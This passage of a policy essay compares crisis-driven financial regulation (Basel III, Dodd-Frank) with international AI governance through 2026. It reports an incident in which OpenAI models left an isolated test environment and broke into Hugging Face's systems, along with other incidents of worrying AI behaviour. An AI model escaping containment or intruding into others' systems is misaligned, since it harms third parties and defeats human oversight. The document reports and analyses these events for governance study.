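When Lehman failed, governments already had a standing committee of experts who knew one another and could start drafting at once. They also had material to work from, because regulators had been studying the crisis since 2007 and the forum that later became the FSB had published 67 recommendations in April 2008. The Committee issued new principles on banks' cash reserves the month Lehman failed.

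Few countries had to agree. The Committee had only 13 member countries when Lehman failed, and it still had fewer than 30 after it expanded in 2009. But the small membership left many affected countries with almost no say. In the Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues describe countries outside the negotiations as having governance imposed on them.

Losses were also widely shared. World trade collapsed and credit became scarce almost everywhere, so even countries with sound banks had a reason to want safer banks abroad. The same paper goes too far in describing all major economies as facing simultaneous bank failures, since Canada and China had nothing comparable to the failures in the United States and Britain.

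These advantages don't fully explain the speed, because three of them were present in 1982. The Committee already existed, it had even fewer members, and banks in many of its countries had lent to Latin America. But it had no agreed way to measure capital until Basel I supplied one, which gave later negotiators a starting point. Banks were also less able to resist in 2009, when many of them depended on public money or guarantees. In 1982 regulators had hoped to keep the damage hidden until banks could afford to recognise their losses. After 2008, voters knew that governments had already paid for the rescue.

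### Basel III after the alarm

The Committee first retreated in January 2013, little more than four years after Lehman collapsed, when it widened the range of assets that counted towards the 30-day requirement and gave banks until 2019 to meet it in full. The dispute over banks' own risk models was more difficult. Basel II had let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, within limits, and some reported much lower risk than others for similar loans.

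The Committee's answer was an "output floor". A bank may use its own models, but its total of risk-weighted assets cannot fall below a set share, f, of what the standard weights would give:

risk-weighted assets = max(total from the bank's models, f × total from the standard weights)

In March 2016 the Basel Committee was considering an output floor of 60 to 90 percent. The floor limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models instead of the standard method. European governments, whose banks relied heavily on models and held many low-risk mortgages, resisted a high floor. The Committee missed its January 2017 target for settling the matter and agreed on 72.5 percent in December 2017.

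The table shows the effect on a hypothetical bank whose loans come to €100 billion under the standard weights but €50 billion under its own models. The last column applies the basic 8 percent requirement.

| Stage | Output floor | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | None | €4.0 billion |
| Range under discussion, 2016 | 60–90% | €4.8–7.2 billion |
| Agreed, 2017 | 72.5% | €5.8 billion |
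| Applied in the EU, 2026 | 55% | €4.4 billion |
| Planned for the EU, 2030 | 72.5% | €5.8 billion, before temporary reliefs |

In 2026, nine years after the agreement, the floor therefore added €0.4 billion to this bank's requirement instead of the €1.8 billion it would add at the agreed figure. The gap should close by 2030 if the EU keeps to its timetable.

That is less certain now that the United States has abandoned the floor. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, says the American decision leaves the EU with difficult choices. The floor matters less for American banks, since the new American plan would make them use standard risk weights for loans anyway. European banks can still argue that they face a restriction their competitors don't.

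The final package was due to take effect in January 2022. In March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading, the Committee postponed it by a year. No large Western economy met the new date.

In July 2023, American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by 16 percent across the affected banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The increase for the largest banks was 19 percent. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank that March had given regulators a new argument for stricter rules, but banks campaigned hard against the plan. In 2024 the Federal Reserve reduced the planned increase for the largest banks to 9 percent, and in March 2026 regulators withdrew the 2023 plan.

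*Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, reproduces regulators' estimates that the new proposal would raise capital requirements for the nine largest banks by only 1.4 percent. Combined with changes to an extra charge on the biggest banks and to the stress tests that simulate a recession, it would cut requirements by 4.8 percent, from about $860 billion to $818 billion. Regulators would adopt Basel's provisions only where they judge them suitable for American banks. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

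The 2023 proposal went beyond the international Basel standard in several places, for example by adding 20 percentage points to the risk weights for home mortgages. The reversal brought the American plan closer to Basel by dropping these additions, but dropping the floor is a retreat from the agreement.

In the European Union, most of the package has applied since January 2025, but the part on banks' trading has not. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the European Commission decided in June to delay the full trading rules from January 2027 to the end of 2029, subject to a veto by governments or the European Parliament. The commissioner responsible said European banks had to be able to "compete on equal terms". The Commission also plans permanent changes to match the United States (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans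 permanent changes to FRTB*).

**United Kingdom.** Regulators postponed the start to January 2027 to see what the United States would do, and delayed the rules for banks' own trading models by another year. In November 2026 the Bank of England proposed a separate cut in large banks' main capital requirement, worth about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, as Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports.

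These delays became easier as alarm faded, but each one also gave other governments a reason to wait. A bank regulator who applies a standard early puts domestic banks at a disadvantage until other countries follow. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reported that the American plan was already prompting demands for similar relief in Europe.

Even so, the rules have not returned to what they were before 2008. In *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects capital to "modestly decrease" but stay substantially above pre-crisis levels. Peters and Hogwood found the same partial decline in the activity of American federal organisations.

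### Crashes, new rules and loosening

Looking at a much longer period, the legal historian Stuart Banner similarly concluded in *What Causes New Securities Regulation? 300 Years of Evidence* (1997) that most major new securities laws in England and the United States came soon after a crash. For example, New York banned public auctions of securities in 1792, weeks after a speculative boom collapsed, and Congress passed the basic American securities laws in 1933 and 1934, after the crash of 1929. Banner's explanation is that people have always distrusted speculation, but the distrust has little political force while prices are rising.

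The Bubble Act, the most famous early case, is a poor fit for the pattern of laws following crashes. Parliament passed it in June 1720, months before the price of South Sea Company shares collapsed, and the company wanted the law because it restrained rivals competing for investors' money. Banner also started from new laws, so the evidence leaves out crashes that didn't lead to any.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, added the second half of the cycle in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation becomes strict after a crash and then weakens as public attention fades. It weakens because large banks are better organised than the public. Millions of investors and taxpayers each have a small stake and lose interest, while a few large banks have a great deal at stake and can pay people to follow every detail of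 the rules. Regulators can do much of the loosening without a new law, by delaying rules, granting exemptions or enforcing rules less often.

Later events in the United States support Coffee's argument. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review listed weaker supervision after the 2018 law among the causes.

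American financial regulation, however, hasn't followed the regular rhythm of a sine curve. Congress took less than eight years to loosen Dodd-Frank, but 66 years to repeal the main separation between commercial and investment banking that it enacted in 1933. A forecaster can expect some loosening after a crisis but can't predict the date from the cycle alone.

Abiad and Mody's *Financial Reform: What Shakes It? What Shapes It?* (2005) gives a more careful test, using data on 35 countries from 1973 to 1996. Banking crises tended to set back financial liberalisation, while balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, tended to advance it. A government short of foreign currency often needs foreign lenders, who may ask for open markets. So a crisis can also lead to looser rules.

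*Financial Policymaking after Crises* (2021), by Saka, Ji and De Grauwe, covers 94 countries from 1973 to 2015. Governments tended to intervene more in finance after a crisis and liberalise again later, as Coffee would expect. These interventions were common only in democracies, which suggests that voters demanded them. But leaders who could not run for re-election intervened more than those who could, and their interventions often favoured established banks. Some post-crisis rules therefore serve private interests that took advantage of the crisis.

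In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), Jihad Dagher of the International Monetary Fund examined ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea bubble to 2008. He found that governments often loosened rules during the boom and tightened them after the bust. His cases raise the possibility that each loosening contributes to the next crisis, but because he chose famous disasters, they can't show how often loosening is harmless.

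### The case against rules made in haste

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the speed reformers admire is a reason for suspicion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared the act's main provisions with existing research. One provision banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but most studies had found no link between such services and worse audits. Many of the provisions were older proposals that their supporters presented as responses to the crisis, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

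In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano argues that legislators act before anyone understands what caused a crisis, and that the resulting laws are very hard to repeal. She proposes that such laws expire after a few years unless the legislature renews them, and that they give regulators wide power to grant exemptions and try alternatives in the meantime.

Coffee objects that this would give the industry a second chance to defeat the law once the public has stopped paying attention. He would pass broad legislation while it is possible and correct mistakes later. The disagreement depends partly on whether crisis rules last too long or fade too soon, and the record since 2008 suggests that both happen. Dodd-Frank is still law, as Romano would predict, but Congress and regulators have weakened many of its requirements, as Coffee would predict.

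Whether a measure survives its expiry date also depends on who is organised to defend or oppose it at the time. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in March 2006. Police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep those powers and could argue for them. Capital requirements have fewer organised defenders, and their opponents are among the best-funded lobbyists.

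Slow preparation doesn't guarantee good rules either. The Committee spent years consulting banks about Basel II, without the pressure of a major crisis, and BIS acknowledges that the need to strengthen it was clear even before Lehman failed. Basel II can't have done much to cause the crisis, since many banks had only just begun to apply it and large American banks had not started, but it left banks with too little capital and too few cash reserves for what followed.

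Romano also objects that the Basel accords' common rules encourage banks everywhere to hold the same assets. If regulators give one kind of asset too low a risk weight, banks in many countries buy it and then lose money together. She would let countries depart from the standards under international review. Because the Basel Committee's standards are not legally binding, countries can already depart from them in practice, but they don't have to show that their alternatives are as safe.

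With an expiry date, governments would have had to decide publicly whether to keep the rules as a whole, instead of departing from them gradually. If Basel III had been set to expire in January 2018, five years after it began to apply, they would have faced that decision four months before Congress loosened Dodd-Frank.

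## Recording what AI shocks have produced so far

Most agreements between governments on AI are also soft law. The main exception is a Council of Europe convention, and no disaster led to it. Two periods of alarm about AI are recent enough to date closely. The first began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and had faded in several important governments by February 2025. The second began in spring 2026 and grew much stronger in July.

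### From ChatGPT to the Paris summit

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release hurt nobody, so it was at most a demonstration, and more of ability than of danger. The warnings about danger came from specialists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About a week later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety.

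The first AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research, but the declaration created no duties. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, and several other governments later set up their own. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

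The focus had moved away from safety by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

| Product of the first alarm | Legal force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
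| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Binding on some companies in the US | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | The US and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Tests models by agreement with companies | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and was still testing new models in 2026 |
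| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Tests models by agreement with companies | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Company commitments at Seoul, May 2024 | None | Most signatories published safety policies, which they can rewrite |

The institutes lasted better than the promises, much as the Office of Economic Opportunity outlived public interest in poverty. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept staff who knew how to test a model.

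Public concern about AI has lasted, although the timing of the summits fits a short half-life for alarm. If alarm halved every three months, about 3 percent of its level at Bletchley would have remained in Paris fifteen months later. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38 percent in December 2022, 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and still 50 percent in mid-2025.

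A change of government explains the American reversal on AI policy better than fading concern does. Trump promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on his first day in office. Pew's question is also a loose measure of urgency, because people can feel uneasy about AI for years without wanting their government to put it ahead of prices or jobs.

### A binding treaty without a disaster

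ChatGPT can't have caused the negotiations over the Council of Europe's AI convention, though it may have influenced the text. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and its committee on AI first met in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the member states negotiated with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The Council's ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, 25 months after the committee's first meeting.

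States that join the convention must make sure that activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people harmed by AI a way to seek a remedy, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine where the context calls for it. The convention doesn't limit model capabilities or provide for inspectors. Members report on their own compliance, which is the second of the four levels of oversight that Wan and colleagues found in arms control.

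The exemptions remove most of what worries people who fear a catastrophe:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state may choose other measures for the rest of the private sector.

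A dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research could therefore fall outside the convention until a test went wrong.

Ten parties signed the convention on its opening day, 5 September 2024. Irish Tech News lists the United States, Britain and the European Union among them. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. Ratification has been slower. The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including three member states of the Council of Europe.

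The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, almost two years after its adoption, and attached a declaration on how it would cover private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the ratification but gives no date for when the convention begins to bind the Union. Because the Union isn't a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from member states.

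The convention shows that governments can accept binding rules on AI without a disaster. It is much weaker evidence that they would limit frontier models, the most capable ones, in calm times, because it mostly avoids restricting the uses that powerful states care about, as do the Outer Space Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers.

### The incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A month later, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

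The incident falls between two of the three kinds of trigger, the demonstration and the near miss. It began as a laboratory test, as a demonstration might, but it did real damage to another company and stopped far short of mass harm, as a near miss does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists two earlier shocks from the same year. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

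The American government had already reacted to the earlier warnings. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how, by late July, the government had spent two months restricting the release of new models. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These measures were binding and came quickly, but one government imposed them alone, without needing any other country's consent.

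The table gives the main international steps and public appeals after 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | What happened | What it produced in writing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 7 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | A request to the US government | No |
| 4 September | 45 | A public letter asks AI companies to agree on a shared pace | A request to companies | No |
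| 21 September | 62 | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control | A declaration | No |
| 22–23 September | 63–64 | Leaders speak at the UN, and company heads brief the Security Council | Speeches | No |
| 25 September | 66 | The US and China announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Parallel statements by the two governments | No |
| 19 November | 121 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Separate accounts of the meeting | No |

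None of these steps gave anyone a mandate to draft a treaty. Governments moved much faster after Chernobyl. The IAEA's Board ordered two conventions 25 days after the explosion, and experts had finished both texts by day 111.

### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the United States to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many signatories didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

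They reasoned that a company that slows down alone loses ground to others, so each wants a government to hold all of them to one standard and check compliance. Banks that want foreign rivals to face the same capital rules reason the same way. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording and had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

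The incident drew attention to the statement, but it can't have been the source of the idea, because Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism almost seven weeks before the disclosure. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement. The work had probably begun before 21 July, since a week is very little time to settle a text among rival companies and collect 1,200 names. If so, advocates already had a solution and the incident gave them a problem to attach it to, as in Kingdon's account.

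The incident also tested the voluntary commitments from the first alarm. OpenAI's safety policy pledges to pause development if risk reaches a "critical" level, until the company has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by 29 July. Altman did say that the incident had forced the company to pause training. The voluntary policy may have contributed to that pause, but OpenAI still decided whether the threshold applied.

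By September, some campaigners no longer expected governments to keep up with advances in AI. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves that independent third parties could verify. They still wanted states, Washington and international bodies to act.

### A week at the United Nations

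World leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly two months after the disclosure, and AI was one of their main subjects. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, describes the sequence of events. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and pointed to the Hugging Face incident. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted their declaration on human control. On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, which was close to the wording of the employees' statement eight weeks earlier.

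On 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman and Amodei, who head two of the largest American AI companies, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In the earlier ozone negotiations, DuPont's support for international limits helped to move the American government.

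Aguirre, who heads the institute, welcomed the calls but thought they were too weak. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt the development of self-improving AI. A government could adopt any of these measures without waiting for a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Most of the preparation for the agreement of 25 September came before the incident, although the agreement looks like a fast response to it. The agreement came 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure, while the hotline of 1963 came almost eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

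A Chinese account from Fudan University dates the official AI dialogue between the United States and China to a summit in November 2023. The two countries held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the round went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. It also reports that an emergency line for AI had already come up in 2023.

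Diplomats clearly planned the 2026 talks without knowing what OpenAI was about to announce. At a state dinner in Beijing on 14 May, Trump invited Xi Jinping to the White House for 24 September (CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026)). Five days later, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for a meeting before Xi's visit.

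Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called the coming meeting the first official one devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and focused on creating the incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point out that the summit then ended without a formal AI agreement. The dialogue and the channel appeared in a White House fact sheet late on 25 September and in a Chinese statement the next day.

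*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The close match shows that officials negotiated the wording, but the texts create no legal duty, so they are not a treaty.

The U.S.-China agreement on a channel for AI alerts is very short. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the negotiators of the 1963 hotline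 specified the equipment it would use.

Trade explains much of why the leaders met, and a modest promise on AI gave both of them something to announce. The same fact sheet covered rare earths, shipping near Iran, Chinese purchases of American coal, and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

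The incident may still have affected the agreement's content. The Chinese announcement in May mentioned only a dialogue, and the channel for incidents was added later. Scholars at Tsinghua University cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason why steady communication had become more important. The incident most likely moved an old proposal up an existing agenda. It is unlikely to explain the whole agreement, because China had already announced the dialogue in May.

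### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during an economic summit in Shenzhen, China. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said the technology must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, after farm products and energy, according to the Chinese account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

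Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention this. Without a shared text, the two sides have no agreed definition of a major operation or of what a human has to do to be involved.

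The Shenzhen promise had a precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered a narrower decision, but both governments put it in writing, and no AI incident had prompted it. The Shenzhen promise is therefore weak evidence that the events of July changed what the two countries would accept. Trade was also still unsettled, and AsiaOne reported that final decisions on the tariff cuts and the trade truce would apparently be made at a G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

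### Whether concern faded

The five measures of urgency probably did not move together after July 2026. Leaders' attention is the easiest to follow because summits have dates. It was higher in late September than in the week after the disclosure, and AI was still on the agenda in November. Some of this attention was due to scheduling, however. The General Assembly meets every September, and the two presidents had arranged their meetings in advance, so the number of speeches would have risen that month even if private alarm had been falling.

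With a half-life of three months, 61 percent of July's urgency would have remained when the United States and China announced their channel, and 40 percent at the time of the Shenzhen talks. If those figures are even roughly right, governments settled for vague statements in September while most of the urgency remained. This suggests they did so because they disagreed about the substance, not because the urgency had faded.

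New events also renewed the alarm before it could fade. OpenAI published its full report on the incident on 26 August, and in late September CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) linked to CBS coverage of six more incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour by OpenAI's AI. Aguirre wrote that a new incident came to light almost daily, though as a campaigner he has a reason to stress this. Because the shocks came so often, nobody can tell from the overall level of alarm how quickly the alarm from any one of them fades.

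Public concern about the incident may have been limited because the news didn't reach many people, rather than because concern faded. A week after the disclosure, a Platformer columnist wrote in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications. Better evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes two rounds of focus groups in the United States. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

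Engagious ran the first round on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Each included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script used warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what people had treated as conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

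The test can't show how large the effect was. The report gives no sample size or scores, and the firm made other changes to the script at the same time. It dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. A fair test would have given half the August participants the new script with the incident and the other half the same script without it.

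Two other findings depend less on that comparison. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident three to four weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, and many were horrified when they learned of it. By Birkland's definition, then, it had not yet been a focusing event for most of these people, and they had no earlier concern about it that could have faded. Campaigners can also still use the incident long after newspapers stop covering it, since most of their listeners will be hearing about it for the first time.

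Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to shut AI down in an emergency. Fear of a disaster therefore wasn't necessary for support, at least in a focus group, where participants give up nothing by supporting regulation. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

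Focus groups can't show whether national opinion rose, held or fell between July and December. Only a poll that asked comparable samples the same question before the disclosure, soon afterwards and again in the winter could do that. Answers to Pew's question had barely changed for two years before the incident, so even a modest lasting rise would stand out.

### The red lines campaign and the UN's dialogue

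The campaign for red lines is easy to assess because it set a deadline. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree never to allow certain uses and behaviours of AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human permission. They wanted the agreement to be in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

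With less than four weeks left, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. The US president, whose country has the leading AI companies, rejected an international scheme in September and warned against regulation again in November. The closest results are the 22 countries' declaration and the promise about military operations that Bessent described. Both resemble red lines, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

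A year was a short time to reach such an agreement. Even the plastic explosives convention, which required little of most states, took 20 months from mandate to adoption, and the red lines campaign never had a mandate.

The UN's own process has survived by requiring less of governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with the scientific panel that later warned about safeguards. Governments had promised both in 2024, well before the shocks of 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that six months of consultation before the Dialogue's summer 2026 session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

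Most groups put safety first in their submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI. That ranking makes a safety treaty from this forum less likely, although poorer countries might accept safety rules in exchange for such help, as they accepted limits on CFCs once richer countries agreed to pay. The Dialogue has a mandate to exchange views but not to negotiate binding rules. Its next full session is due in New York in 2027.

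## Judging whether AI would follow the historical pattern

In the count of disasters, about 40 percent of those whose harm crossed a border were followed by a treaty within five years. AI differs from oil tankers, reactors and CFCs in at least six ways that should raise or lower that chance for an AI disaster. The size of the change depends on what the treaty requires, so the table gives separate judgements for a treaty that only requires governments to report incidents and one that limits the most capable models.

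| Difference from past cases | Chance of a reporting treaty | Chance of a treaty limiting models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear causes of harm | Little change | Lower |
| No body able to convene governments and draft | Slightly lower, and slower | Lower, and slower |
| Rivalry between the United States and China | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Control by private companies | Slightly lower | Could go either way |
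| Weak means of verification | Little change | Much lower |
| Capabilities that change faster than treaties | Slightly lower | Lower |

### How AI differs from the precedents

Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but they may not be able to trace a disaster to an AI system. If someone released an engineered virus, studying the virus might not reveal whether a chatbot had helped design it. The best evidence would be the AI company's records of the conversations, which the company might have deleted. If the culprit had run an open model on a private computer, there might be no records. This difficulty shouldn't much change a forecast of whether a disaster would lead to a treaty, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what was causing the ozone hole. But it could change what the treaty covers, since governments that blame a terrorist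 may negotiate about laboratories and leave AI out.

AI has no international body that could do what the IAEA did in 1986, when experts finished two conventions within three months of getting a mandate. In July 2025, China became the first major power to propose a dedicated AI institution, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects any plan led by China to fail without equally strong American support, because countries that joined it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Creating an institution through the UN would also be difficult. Governments at a 2024 UN summit did not want an ambitious AI institution and had no money for one, according to Chesterman (2026) in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. Still, the lack of an institution mostly causes delay, since governments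 can create one after a crisis, as they did with the IMO's Legal Committee after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground.

Rivalry matters more. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals too, but each wanted fewer weapons pointed at it, which only the other could provide. Leicht argues that Washington needs little from other countries on AI, because it can regulate its own companies and controls much of the supply of chips. An agreement to keep dangerous AI away from third parties is easier to imagine. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, and Leicht thinks the spread of destabilising AI to rogue groups could also bring the great powers together.

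Private companies also controlled CFC production, so private control of AI isn't new. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes once a treaty restricted CFCs, while an AI company has no other product to replace a banned model. But a limit on every company would stop rivals from overtaking the leaders, which is why employees and executives asked for one in July 2026. The companies also hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, less than the major companies spend in a week. Chesterman still cautions against treating states as powerless, since they control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves.

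AI's rapid development is a problem for any treaty with a fixed text. If governments had agreed to negotiate a treaty on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had worked at the pace of the pandemic negotiators, they would have adopted it at the end of April 2026. Earlier that month, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for many years. A treaty written with the chatbots of 2022 in mind might have contained nothing about such a model.

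Waiting until the danger is clear makes AI harder to regulate. Chesterman cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: rules are easy to impose early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which ones are needed, but by the time the harms are clear, acting on them is expensive. If banks and hospitals already depend on a model when it causes a disaster, switching it off will do harm too. A procedure for adjusting limits without ratification, like the Montreal Protocol's, would help an agreement keep up with fast progress in AI. Fast progress also produces more shocks, and so more chances to negotiate.

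### What inspectors could check

A treaty could limit the computation that goes into a model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. Computation is the easiest of these to check. The largest training runs need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could also compare sales records with what they find on site.

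None of this shows what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Researchers have proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, and the company would repeat short stretches of the declared training run to show that the snapshots match. If a share f of the chips is working on a hidden run, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is about:

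1 − (1 − f)^n

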